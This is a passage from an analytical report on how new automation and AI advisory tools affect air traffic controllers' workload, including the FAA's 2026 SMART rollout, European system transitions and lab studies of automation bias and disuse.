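NATS has published more about a different system, the electronic strips at its Prestwick center in Scotland. The strips mainly displayed and recorded flight data, so Prestwick is better evidence about a new way of working than about advice. It is still the most informative case here because the first attempt failed. Turley and Janes (2015) explain in *Using workload data to manage the deployment of change* that NATS withdrew the system partly because of workload.

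The simulations had not prepared NATS for this. They left out some of what makes the job hard, such as telephone calls that interrupt the planner, and traffic that would have been demanding in the real control room did not feel demanding in the simulator. This is a good reason to be cautious about any simulator trial that finds a tool easy to use.

NATS had also collected more than 18,000 controller ratings of workload and situation awareness during live operations at Prestwick and Swanwick over 18 months. At similar levels of workload, controllers spent more of their time with unsatisfactory situation awareness when using the electronic strips than when using paper, a difference that the workload ratings alone would not have shown.

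Before trying again, NATS reduced typing, for example by having the software fill in some heights and carry headings and speeds forward from the previous sector. Supervisors then kept each controller's workload at or below a low-to-moderate level, where the data suggested that controllers would maintain situation awareness. A second team stood by with paper strips so that controllers could switch back at any moment. Controllers gave ratings at the end of each session, which managers used to decide when to allow more traffic.

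During this period, controllers rated their situation awareness as good or better 90 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent under the old system. Nobody reported being overloaded. The ratings improved with time, which Turley and Janes think may reflect growing familiarity. After a few months, NATS withdrew the paper team, and later all controllers were using the new strips full time at the old traffic levels.

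Self-ratings can miss lost situation awareness, so the 90 percent is less reassuring than the same score on questions with right answers. But NATS had a baseline from live work, which few other operators have published, and took the same measures before, during and after the failure. Turley and Janes report that NATS used the method again for iFACTS but give no iFACTS figures.

### Cutting traffic while controllers learn

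Operators often limit traffic for a while after a big change. NATS's *What happens when an airspace change goes live* (2026) describes the routine for new airspace designs. Managers may reduce capacity in the affected sectors and sometimes in neighboring ones, monitor controllers' workload and situation awareness, typically for a few weeks, and raise capacity in steps. Operators use much the same approach for new computer systems, though the size and length of the capacity cuts vary a lot.

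Germany's air traffic provider, DFS, introduced VAFORIT at its Karlsruhe center in December 2010. The system removed paper strips and gave controllers conflict detection, a way to test clearances, and warnings when aircraft strayed from their planned path. DFS ended its initial operations phase the next month, according to ATC Network's *New ATS system P1/VAFORIT at UAC Karlsruhe*. DFS later reported that the system had allowed 11 percent more capacity, according to ATC Network's *Capacity gains with new ATS system in Karlsruhe*. Neither announcement gives the extent to which DFS limited traffic during the change, so the later gain can't be compared with any early loss. The 11 percent figure also measures capacity rather than workload, so controllers could have been working just as hard as before.

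The French case is better documented. DSNA, the French provider, estimates that 4-Flight changed nearly 80 percent of the system its controllers had been using. It removed paper strips and added a tool that checks for conflicts up to five minutes ahead and alerts the tactical controller who enters an unsafe clearance. DSNA's *Technical Modernisation of the French ATM System for En-Route Control Centres* (2022) traces the preparations to brief night trials on real traffic in 2017. By 2020, controllers at Reims had used 4-Flight to handle 641 flights over three days.

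Reims began using 4-Flight on April 5, 2022, at 70 percent of its normal capacity. Managers rerouted some flights through the Paris, Brest and Bordeaux centers and foreign airspace. They then raised the limit sector by sector, depending on how complex the traffic was. DSNA declared the system operational on June 14, ten weeks after the start, but capacity may have returned to normal on a different date.

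In the week before the start, Mumford (2022) made a more pessimistic forecast in *Traffic Jam in Europe*. Mumford expected capacity to be cut by at least half for two weeks, with about 10 percent then returning every four weeks and normal capacity by the end of July. That end date is hard to reconcile with the pace, since recovery from half capacity would have lasted into September. Starting from the 70 percent that DSNA reports, the same pace would have brought Reims back to normal around July 12, so mid-July is a fair guess for the recovery.

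DSNA scheduled Marseille to follow on December 6, 2022. That May, about 50 controllers there had spent eight hours testing 4-Flight with nearly 1,200 flights. DSNA describes the exercise both as a live trial and as shadow mode.

Planners set out the whole recovery for Paris in advance. *European Network Operations Plan 2024-2029* (Vincent and Russo, 2024) lists these reductions alongside those for other projects.

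| Change | Cut in capacity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Flight at Paris (planned) | 22 to 26 percent | November 5 to December 10, 2024 |
| | None, after a return to the old system | Most of December 11 to January 6 |
| | 22 to 26 percent | January 7 to 19, 2025 |
| | 15 to 20 percent | January 20 to February 11 |
| | About 10 percent | February 12 to March 16 |
| New version of 4-Flight at Reims (planned) | 20 percent | One week in March 2025 |
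| System upgrade at Brussels (planned) | 50 percent during the move, then 25 falling to 15 | October 19 to 27, 2024 |

Paris planned a total of 15 weeks of reduced capacity on 4-Flight, with as deep a cut in January as in November. The planners evidently either didn't expect five weeks of practice in the autumn to let controllers handle more traffic after the break, or preferred not to risk it. An update to a familiar system needs much less time. LFV, Sweden's national provider, reduced capacity at its Stockholm center for two weeks after an upgrade, then held it at 80 percent for a third week (LFV, 2013).

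LFV reported very little delay from its cut, but it had made the change in early January, when European traffic is usually light. For Reims, *Review of 2022* (Moore and Peregrine, 2023) marks the arrival of 4-Flight on a EUROCONTROL chart of that year's traffic and delay. The chart can't show how many minutes of delay were due to 4-Flight, because traffic was also recovering from the pandemic that spring and the closure of Ukrainian airspace was changing routes across Europe.

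Delay figures for one center would not capture all of the disruption. Flights that avoided Reims added work for controllers elsewhere, who had no new system to learn. Disruption also began before the new system started, because each of the 250 controllers at Reims needed 13 days of training. DSNA warned that, outside the busiest periods, training could take up to a quarter of controllers at its pilot centers away from traffic. At Bordeaux and Brest, the plan was to open one or two fewer sectors on many training days.

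### How a traffic cut hides the workload

Cutting traffic while a new tool is introduced protects controllers and passengers, and it would be irresponsible not to do so just to get cleaner data. But it makes it very hard to tell afterwards how much the tool added to controllers' workload at first.

In the earlier example, a tactical controller spends 60 seconds on each aircraft and handles 42 an hour, which fills the 42 minutes of work that EUROCONTROL's method allows. If a new system raised the time per aircraft to 75 seconds and managers cut traffic by 30 percent, to 29 aircraft, the controller would be busy for about 36 minutes of the hour. Each aircraft would take 25 percent more work, but the controller would probably report an easier hour.

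The largest increase that a cut can hide in this way is

hidden increase per aircraft = 1 / (1 − cut) − 1

A 10 percent cut can hide an 11 percent increase, a 20 percent cut a 25 percent increase, and a 30 percent cut, like the one at Reims, a 43 percent increase.

The recovery is no easier to interpret, because controllers are gaining practice and engineers are fixing the software while managers let traffic back in. If workload ratings stay level for three months, the tool may never have been a burden, or managers may have added aircraft just as fast as the burden faded. Supervisors at Prestwick aimed for level ratings, adjusting traffic to keep workload in a set range. Turley and Janes don't report how many aircraft the controllers could handle at that workload each month, which would be more informative than the ratings.

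The date when capacity returns to normal is also a weak substitute for a workload measure, because it depends on how cautious managers are, how many staff they have and whether the summer peak is coming. Analysts could learn more by comparing hours before and after the change in which the same sector handled the same number and mix of aircraft. For a sector under a 30 percent cut, that means collecting workload ratings during its quieter hours before the cut begins. The European plan that Vincent and Russo describe requires operators to supply dates, affected sectors and capacity figures, but not workload data.

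### Aimee and Project BlueBird

Aimee, a camera-based aid for tower controllers, is the AI tool that has come closest to live use in British control rooms. NATS was testing it at Heathrow in 2025. According to Scientific American, it combines camera images with transcribed radio calls and can check, for example, that an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway. This could save the controller from checking a distant spot by eye, but each error could add an extra check.

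The article describes what Aimee can detect but includes no workload measurements. A useful trial would record how often controllers still check the runway themselves after Aimee has reported it clear. If they always check, the tool saves them little work. Never checking would save them a good deal more, but they would then depend entirely on the cameras.

Project BlueBird has the more ambitious goal of building an AI agent that could control a sector by itself. In the magazine Aerospace America, Karp and Iannotta describe a preparatory trial in which an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers worked the recorded traffic above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and their comments helped developers make the simulated airspace more realistic. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising".

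The team planned shadow trials at Swanwick for 2026. An agent would receive live flight data and send its instructions to simulated copies of the flights. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only out of the operations room. The University of Warwick researcher's account in Stuff includes no shadow-trial results or workload data.

Even a successful trial of this design would not show how advice affects workload, because no controller would read the agent's output. BlueBird could instead have a second pair of controllers shadow the live traffic, as at Malmö, while an agent makes suggestions, and time how long the pair take to judge each suggestion. But the traffic would soon stop matching their plans, and they would have to keep adjusting to someone else's decisions.

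## What does the FAA's 2026 rollout of SMART show?

The FAA's AI flow-planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), is already in use nationwide and has affected real flights since September 2026. The FAA has reported how much time and fuel the tool saved, but did not include workload results with those figures.

SMART's output goes to specialists and traffic managers, not to the tactical controllers who separate aircraft. It affects those controllers only through the traffic that arrives in their sectors.

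### From contract to nationwide use in 20 weeks

The FAA announced on June 22, 2026, that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence to supply SMART and a new data system for the FAA's national Command Center. SMART uses the same data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The wider contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. Before the award, Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the first demonstration would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

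The FAA began using SMART on September 21 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) says the tool started in a limited mode.

On October 9, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA in a letter to pause SMART and answer a long list of questions by October 19. On October 13, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the FAA's safety work on SMART, its deployment plans and the measures it was using to judge the tool.

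The FAA went ahead and extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers on November 10. The announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.

The expansion came 50 days after the launch, though the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation, ending December 20, would come first. Expanding early isn't necessarily careless, since medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because a treatment is clearly working. But they normally set the rule for doing so in advance, and the FAA has not published one for SMART. The evaluation may be continuing alongside the wider use. *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) reported in September that full implementation was expected by 2028, so some planned functions may not be running yet even though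 SMART covers all 22 centers.

Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Representative Rick Larsen, sent a second letter on November 24. They criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked for proof of validation by November 30. They also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of November 13, which resulted from a telecommunications failure. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

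The FAA declined to comment on the second letter and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. As of early December, neither a reply nor a GAO decision on the audit appears to be public, and there is no sign of a controller survey.

### How a recommendation reaches a sector

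SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The recommendations then go to air traffic facilities. Ryan reports that local managers there decide whether to carry them out.

Suppose SMART predicts that storms will push 46 aircraft through one sector between five and six o'clock, and that 30 will fly through the sector next to it. The local managers agree to move four flights to the quieter sector. If each aircraft takes 60 seconds of the tactical controller's time, as in the earlier time budget, work in the busy sector falls from 46 minutes of the hour to 42, and work in the quieter sector rises from 30 minutes to 34. The total is the same, but the controller who was closer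 to overload has four more minutes for monitoring and recovery.

Workload problems come from too many aircraft in one place at one time. The best argument that SMART can help a controller who never sees it is that a traffic manager can prevent this congestion an hour beforehand more easily than a tactical controller can manage it as it happens.

How much controller workload SMART saves depends on when the route changes. If the crew gets the new route before takeoff, the tactical controllers along the way just see a flight on a different path. If the aircraft is already flying, a controller has to read the new route to the crew, listen to them repeat it and update the flight data. The FAA describes SMART as a tool for planning before departure, which should spare en route controllers most of that work.

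It also depends on the forecast. In the example, the storm might drift over the quieter sector instead. If pilots there start asking for turns around it and the time per aircraft rises to 75 seconds, 34 aircraft will take the controller 42.5 minutes, compared with 37.5 for the original 30. The controller then has a harder hour because of a recommendation he or she never saw and couldn't question.

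A tactical controller can learn when to doubt conflict alerts but can't do the same with SMART, because its recommendations reach the sector as changed routes or delayed flights, and the controller may not know that software was involved. Only the specialists and managers can learn from SMART's mistakes, and only if someone tells them what happened in the sector.

The October letter asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists can override a recommendation after local leaders have accepted it. If a tactical controller can turn the flight back on their own, a poor recommendation adds one clearance to the controller's workload. If the controller first has to call a supervisor, who calls the traffic manager, correcting the recommendation takes up three people's time.

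### The work of judging recommendations

Local managers now have the added task of judging each recommendation. If a manager spends four minutes on each one and accepts one in three, each accepted reroute takes an average of 12 minutes of the manager's time. That may be well worth it for the passengers on the flight, but it adds to the manager's workload unless SMART replaces other work.

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the June contract announcement, describes a system in which weather, airport capacity and other data sit in separate places, so staff must consult numerous screens and spreadsheets. The new software would put the data in one view. This kind of help seemed to benefit the volunteers in the FAA's rerouting experiment. If one view saved a manager half an hour of searching per shift, it would offset the time spent on seven recommendations at four minutes each.

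But the person who has to judge a recommendation may not be the one SMART saves from searching for data. In the chain Ryan describes, specialists in Washington analyze SMART's data. A local manager who receives their recommendation without the data behind it would still have to check the weather and the sector counts the old way before agreeing.

The single view is for planning traffic days, weeks or months ahead, which is traffic managers' work. It doesn't directly help tactical controllers, who talk to pilots. The FAA's announcement says that "controllers" have to use the many screens and will get the single view, but that word ordinarily suggests tactical controllers.

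### What the 180 reroutes measure

According to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by November 10, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That totals 30 hours of flight time or delay and nearly 14,400 gallons.

These are efficiency results, useful to airlines and passengers, but Ryan's account of them doesn't give a baseline. The ten minutes could be measured against the route the airline had filed or against a delay that SMART had predicted. In the second case, the saving would look larger if SMART had overestimated the delay.

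The averages also cover only the rerouted flights. They leave out the time staff spent on recommendations nobody adopted, and any delay to other flights that ended up behind a rerouted one. The word "helped" could include reroutes that traffic managers would have made anyway.

The figures are too small to show much about whether SMART raises or lowers workload. There were 3.6 reroutes a day, and the ten minutes saved on each flight spares controllers roughly one sector crossing. At 60 seconds of work per crossing, that is less than four minutes of controllers' time a day, spread over everyone working traffic in the region, which is too little for any questionnaire to detect.

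This average could still greatly understate the benefit. Removing four flights from a sector during its busiest 15 minutes may help a controller far more than removing forty from quiet sectors, where it would barely change anyone's workload. To distinguish these cases, analysts would need to know when each reroute took effect and how busy the sectors on the old and new routes were at the time.

### The case for SMART

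In the June announcement, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford listed "easing controller workload" among the benefits of managing the airspace before flights depart. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy stressed that a human would always manage the airspace and that SMART only provided better information. He has also called SMART "dumb AI". The president of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has described it as preplanning.

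That description fits the chain of decisions, and it means that one of the main worries about AI in the control room, direct distraction, hardly applies to the tactical controller. The risk is close to zero, even if the recommendations are poor, because SMART puts no advisory on that controller's screen and so can't interrupt a clearance or crowd an aircraft's label.

The claim that SMART reduces workload is harder to accept without data, partly because the FAA also wants it to increase airspace capacity. These aims compete, yet achieving either would count as a success for SMART. If smoother traffic lowers a sector's peak from 46 aircraft an hour to 42, the controller's work becomes easier. But if managers then schedule more flights, the peak returns to 46 and the airlines benefit instead of the controller.

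Lower staffing could also cancel out the workload saving, as it may have done with the conflict probe URET. SMART takes controller staffing into account, so it can help managers match traffic to the people available, which would protect controllers on short-staffed days. But it could also make short staffing easier to tolerate, and a manager who relied on SMART to keep peaks low would have a problem if it failed. One question in the November letter was how operations would stay reliable during a SMART outage.

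Airlines have supported the idea of SMART more firmly than its launch. Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, praised SMART in the FAA's announcement and said airlines were coordinating closely with the agency. But according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), Politico reported three days before the launch that airlines still couldn't get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out. The October letter quotes airline industry officials' view that the tool was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". An airline can want better flow planning and still want to know in advance how it will affect its schedule.

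### The lawmakers' objections

The lawmakers had heard from several sources, whom they don't name, that frontline staff learned of the rollout a few days beforehand or not at all. The FAA's account isn't public. If the sources are right, the short notice mattered little to a tactical controller whose display did not change, but much more to a local traffic manager, who had to start judging recommendations from an unfamiliar system in one of the country's busiest regions. Even a short briefing might have helped, as it did for the volunteers in the rerouting experiment.

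The October letter also describes automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, as a particular risk for overworked staff. Here too the concern applies mainly to the specialists and managers. Having several people handle each recommendation should catch more errors, but each of them may assume that someone else has checked it properly. A local manager who receives a recommendation by way of Washington and the Command Center may be reluctant to reject it, especially when there is little time to check it. A high acceptance rate could therefore reflect either good advice or weak checking.

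The lawmakers who requested a GAO audit also warned that SMART could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". SMART seems unlikely to interfere directly as long as its output goes only to the managers. Hallucination usually means that a generative model has made something up, but the FAA describes SMART as predicting traffic flows, and the more obvious risk there is a wrong forecast. The lawmakers asked which AI models SMART uses, and a public answer would show how seriously to take the concern about hallucination.

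Their strongest objection is that the FAA has not disclosed how it would judge the tool. They asked what data the agency would track during the 90 days, which results would count as success, and who would evaluate them. Without those answers, nobody outside the agency can tell whether 180 reroutes met the FAA's target, or what result would have delayed the expansion. They also asked about the FAA's safety review steps and the federal rules on high-impact AI, which a later section covers.

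On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend it. A conversation with Bedford then eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). A week later he still helped to lead the October letter, and asked the FAA to demonstrate SMART's safety through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing.

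### The workload data that would have helped

An evaluation of SMART's effect on workload would have needed data from each group whose work it could change.

| Who | What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Washington and at the Command Center | Recommendations produced, dropped and passed on | How much checking happens before local managers see the advice |
| Local traffic managers | Time spent on each recommendation, telephone calls, the decision and the reason | Whether SMART saves them more time than it takes |
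| Tactical controllers | Workload and situation awareness ratings after each session, aircraft in the sector every 15 minutes, routes changed in flight | Whether the peaks get lower and the work gets easier |
| Planner controllers | Calls to other sectors about rerouted flights | Whether coordination work has moved to them |

Some of this may already exist. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log. If it does and the entries are timestamped, analysts could match each decision with the number of aircraft in the affected sectors. They would still need to judge whether each decision was right, because the harm from poor advice doesn't always show up in workload ratings.

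The ratings should have started before September 21, to give a baseline like the one NATS had at Prestwick. Ideally, an outside body would collect them anonymously. The November letter cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the speed of the rollout. Employees who believe these reports, accurate or not, may be reluctant to say the tool has made their job harder.

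A simple comparison of Washington before and after the launch would also be misleading, because traffic and weather change in the autumn. Analysts could correct for this with a center that did not yet have SMART:

effect of SMART = (change in Washington) − (change at the other center over the same weeks)

Suppose the average workload rating in busy periods fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Washington and from 4.5 to 4.3 at the other center. The effect of SMART would be −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2, half of Washington's total drop. The other center would need to be far enough away that flights rerouted around Washington did not pass through it.

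The FAA had such comparison centers for 50 days, until the expansion ended the comparison. The trial began after most of the summer thunderstorms had passed, and the expansion came before the Thanksgiving rush, when a tool for preventing congestion should be most useful.

The FAA could still adopt a better design by choosing at random the days on which a facility receives SMART's recommendations. On the other days, the tool would run in shadow mode, with its recommendations stored but not shown to anyone at the facility. Over 90 days, each facility would have about 45 days with the advice and 45 without, in similar traffic and weather. Controllers keep aircraft apart in the same way whether or not SMART is on, so the main drawback of a day without it would be some avoidable delay.

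The FAA can probably still reconstruct sector counts, route changes and radio time for the first weeks in Washington from its records, but it will have the ratings only if someone was collecting them at the time.

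## Does early distraction fade with experience?

People usually get faster with a new tool, so an AI adviser may well distract controllers less in its third month than in its first week. But lower workload ratings would not be enough to show this. A tactical controller's ratings can fall because the controller has become quicker at judging the advice, which is what developers hope for, but also because the controller has started to ignore the advice or stopped checking it.

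Ignoring a tool that would have helped is called disuse. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley contrast it with misuse, which means relying on automation too much and can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Automation bias is a form of misuse. They also found that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation and when, so one control room could easily contain controllers who ignore a helpful tool, controllers who rely on it too much, and controllers who use it appropriately.

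### How to tell skill from neglect

Suppose a controller's average workload without a tool is 3.0 on the five-point ISA scale and rises to 3.6 in the first week with an AI adviser. The invented figures below show what the controller's results might be some months later in each case.

| | First week | Quicker judging | Disuse | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
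| Seconds from first look to decision | 15 | 8 | Seldom looks | 3 |
| Checks the aircraft before accepting | 95% | 90% | Seldom accepts | 30% |
| Accepts good advice | 80% | 85% | 15% | 98% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 20% | 10% | 5% | 80% |

The rating falls in all three cases. If the controller stops using the tool, the rating should return to its baseline of about 3.0, because the controller is working as before. A lasting fall well below the baseline therefore suggests that the controller is using the tool, but it can't show whether the controller is checking the advice.

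The time controllers take to judge advice has the same weakness, since it falls both when they become more skilled and when they become careless. Gaze records help because they show whether a controller looked at the nearby aircraft before deciding. But a controller can look at an aircraft without working out where it will be in five minutes, so gaze records are better evidence that a check was missed than that it was done well.

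The overall acceptance rate can be misleading too. If 5 percent of the advice is wrong, the skilled controller in the table accepts about 81 percent of all advice. A controller who accepted four suggestions out of five at random would have almost the same rate. Evaluators need to separate good advice from bad:

discrimination = share of good advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

This is 60 percentage points in the first week and 75 for the controller who has become more skilled. It drops to 10 with disuse and 18 with automation bias.

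Nobody can deliberately give controllers wrong advice about real aircraft, so this test belongs in a simulator. It also needs more than a handful of errors. A controller who accepts one in five wrong suggestions still has a 33 percent chance of rejecting all of the first five. But frequent errors would teach controllers to distrust the tool and check its advice more than they normally do. A better design would give each controller only a few wrong suggestions, hidden among many good ones, and combine the results from many controllers.

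The test should include conflicts that the tool misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* distinguishes compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting that there is no problem when no alarm sounds). Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, but a system that sounds many alarms also misses few problems, so reliance can stay high. A controller might reject most of the tool's suggestions and still stop searching for conflicts it hasn't flagged.

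The wording of a workload scale can also make it hard to tell whether distraction fades. In the simulation that Kraut and colleagues describe, controllers rated their workload 5 out of 6 if they were having trouble keeping track of the traffic and were "relying heavily on automation tools". A controller who had learned to use the tools well and found the work comfortable would still fit the second half of that description. A scale for tracking how workload changes with experience of a tool shouldn't mention tools.

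### A simple learning curve

If controllers do become quicker, their workload will probably fall steeply at first and then level off. A simple curve with this shape is

workload after t shifts = final level + (first level − final level) × exp(−t/T)

where exp is the exponential function and T sets the pace of learning. About 63 percent of the eventual fall happens in the first T shifts, and about 95 percent in the first 3T.

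The table compares two hypothetical tools, one with a final level of 2.8 and the other with a final level of 3.2. For both, the baseline is still 3.0, the first level is still 3.6, and T is 10 shifts.

| Shifts with the tool | Final level 2.8 | Final level 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 3.29 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.35 |
| 14 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 20 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| 30 | 2.84 | 3.22 |

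With the better tool, workload returns to the baseline when exp(−t/10) = 0.25, which is after about 14 shifts. If evaluators stopped the trial after 10 shifts, they would find workload still above the baseline and wrongly reject the tool. They would make a bigger mistake if they averaged the ratings from all 10, because the average would be about 3.3.

The other tool also becomes less distracting, but only two-thirds of the early increase in workload disappears. The remaining 0.2 points last for as long as controllers use the tool. At 10 shifts, the two tools are only a quarter of a point apart and ratings for both are still improving, so they would be easy to confuse. A trial should continue until the ratings have clearly levelled off, which takes about 30 shifts in this example.

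Returning to the baseline doesn't make up for the extra effort of the first weeks. If we treat every step on the scale as equally large, the better tool takes about 40 shifts, or eight weeks at five shifts a week, to save as much effort as it added.

Ten shifts is only an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured T for controllers who use an AI adviser. T probably depends on how much advice controllers see. A tool that gives 24 advisories an hour offers far more practice per shift than one that gives two a day. The capacity cuts that protect controllers while a tool is being introduced also leave them with fewer cases to learn from.

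Evaluators should count shifts from the day each controller started using the tool, because a calendar average mixes beginners with experienced users. They should also keep collecting ratings from controllers who stop using it. Suppose the tool is voluntary, and half the controllers rate their workload with it at 3.0 and the other half at 4.0. If the second group stops using it, the average among users falls from 3.5 to 3.0, even though no controller's rating has fallen with experience.

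### When NASA introduced tools in phases

Workload doesn't always change smoothly when new functions are introduced one after another. In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, Gomez, Martin and colleagues (2013) describe a NASA simulation in which five current or recently retired tactical controllers worked high-altitude sectors based on airspace near Cleveland. A supervisor could assign them a planner when they needed one.

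The simulation had four phases of two days each. In each phase, controllers trained on the first day and completed six 40-minute runs on the second. From one phase to the next, traffic increased, more aircraft could receive text messages, and the software did more. The researchers expected workload to fall with each phase.

| Phase | Traffic | Main help with conflicts | Workload (1 to 7) | Situation awareness (−5 to 13) |
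|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Day | Today's level | Warnings | About 4 for most scales | 4.87 |
| Minimum | 20% more | Warnings and a tool for testing routes | About half a point lower | 7.00 |
| Moderate | 50% more | Suggested solutions | Close to Current Day | 5.6 |
| Maximum | Nearly double | Software solves most conflicts itself | Low or very low | 10.93 |

The Moderate phase did not fit this pattern. Controllers also found it significantly less acceptable than the other three phases, and the researchers counted 15 of the 25 losses of separation there. Heavier traffic led to more conflicts, but this only partly explains the losses, which rose from 1.2 percent of detected conflicts in the Minimum phase to 2.1 percent in the Moderate phase. The Maximum phase had almost as many detected conflicts as the Moderate phase but far fewer losses.

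In the Moderate phase, controllers could ask an automatic resolver for a solution and then send it to the aircraft. They asked for solutions to only 22 percent of conflicts and rejected 54 percent of the solutions they received, so they accepted one for about a tenth of all conflicts. Some of this low use was unavoidable because the resolver worked only for aircraft with the text link, which made up about half of the traffic.

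In questionnaires after the runs, however, controllers reported using the resolver at least 80 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible, because a controller who tried the resolver only once in a run had still used it. But an evaluator with only the questionnaires would have missed how little of the work the resolver did.

Distrust doesn't seem to be the reason, since controllers rated the resolver's accuracy at 5.53 out of 7 and their confidence in its advice at 5.5. Gomez and colleagues think controllers kept working in their old way, finding their own solutions while also monitoring the software. That would add the work of using an advisory tool without saving them much work in return.

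The time available also seems to have mattered. For conflicts a few minutes away, controllers ranked full automation most useful, solving the problem by hand second, and suggested headings last. For conflicts further ahead, they ranked the resolver first, ahead of software that sent its solutions automatically. Controllers may want suggestions only when they have time to judge them.

The results cannot show whether more practice would have fixed the problems in the Moderate phase. Traffic, equipment and tools changed together and in the same order for everyone, and controllers had one day of training with the new functions. The low workload at the end isn't evidence of learning either, because by then controllers were responsible only for the exceptions the software couldn't handle.

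Still, the study shows why an early trend shouldn't be assumed to continue. Someone who saw only the first two phases would have expected workload to keep falling. Gomez and colleagues suggest introducing the resolver when traffic is 30 or 40 percent above today's level, instead of 50, so that controllers can get to know it before they need it.

### What changes between the first session and the second

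Laboratory experiments can have people make many more decisions and compare those made with and without advice. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) asked 24 people to decide whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. Most were students, and none was described as a controller. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two sessions up to 10 days apart. Half of the decisions came with advice that was right 90 percent of the time.

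In the first session, people took an average of 2.61 seconds to answer correctly with advice and 2.22 seconds without it. In the second, they took 1.95 seconds with advice and 1.82 without. The extra time with advice fell from 0.39 seconds to 0.13, which looks like the early distraction fading.

Between sessions, people became 0.66 seconds faster with advice, but they also became 0.40 seconds faster without it. Comparing only the aided times before and after can therefore be misleading, because about 60 percent of the improvement came from practice at the task itself. Experienced controllers have already had that practice, so they would probably improve less.

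These averages also seem to give right and wrong advice equal weight, although only one suggestion in ten was wrong, which would exaggerate the everyday slowdown. When the advice was right, decisions took 2.08 seconds, hardly longer than the 2.03 seconds for matching decisions made without advice. When it was wrong, people who still found the right answer took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02.

Strickland and colleagues studied how the advice affected decisions using a mathematical model in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the person chooses whichever reaches its threshold first. Advice mostly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer and did little to speed up evidence for the recommended one. People therefore still had to look at the aircraft, but wrong advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the correct answer.

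This effect was weaker in the second session. The extra time may have shrunk partly because people paid less attention to the advice, which would be a mild form of disuse. Response times alone can't distinguish disuse from improved skill.

Accuracy was 89 percent without advice, 94 percent with correct advice and 73 percent with wrong advice. With nine correct suggestions for every wrong one, accuracy averages about 92 percent, three points higher than without advice. People who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79). Controllers who benefit a great deal from an AI adviser are therefore good candidates for extra testing with wrong advice.

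The experiment probably encouraged more checking than work in a control room does. Participants lost much more of their bonus for accepting wrong advice than for rejecting right advice, and they learned of every mistake immediately. A controller who accepts a poor but safe suggestion may never find out that it was poor.

*Automated decision aids* describes a similar experiment with aids that were right 75 or 95 percent of the time. Participants trusted the less reliable aid less, and it had a smaller effect on their choices and response times. People evidently adjust to the quality of advice, but *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports large differences in how participants learned. A smooth average curve could therefore combine people who adjusted quickly with others who hardly adjusted at all.

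### Studies that last for months

No published study seems to have measured qualified controllers' workload throughout their first weeks with an AI adviser. The Prestwick ratings covered months of live work, but with electronic flight strips rather than AI advice.

The closest controlled study, *The Effects of Early Training with Automation Tools* (Battiste, Choi and colleagues, 2013), followed 24 student controllers learning a different kind of tool in a 16-week radar course in California. The software let them send instructions to some aircraft by text and helped them test new routes. One group trained from the start with 75 percent of aircraft equipped for text instructions. The other trained with 25 percent or none for the first half of the course.

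After eight weeks, the students with more early experience of the tools gave 42 percent of their altitude instructions by voice, and by the final exam they gave 59 percent that way. The other group hardly changed, going from 56 to 55 percent. Students who had mastered the basic skills by the middle of the course also used voice more than those who had not.

The move back to voice may have been good judgment, though a designer might see it as disuse. Voice is faster than working through menus, and the pilot confirms the instruction immediately. Students who gave more of their instructions by voice tended to hand aircraft on sooner. Falling use is a bad sign only if the tool would have helped, so evaluators need to know how well controllers do without it.

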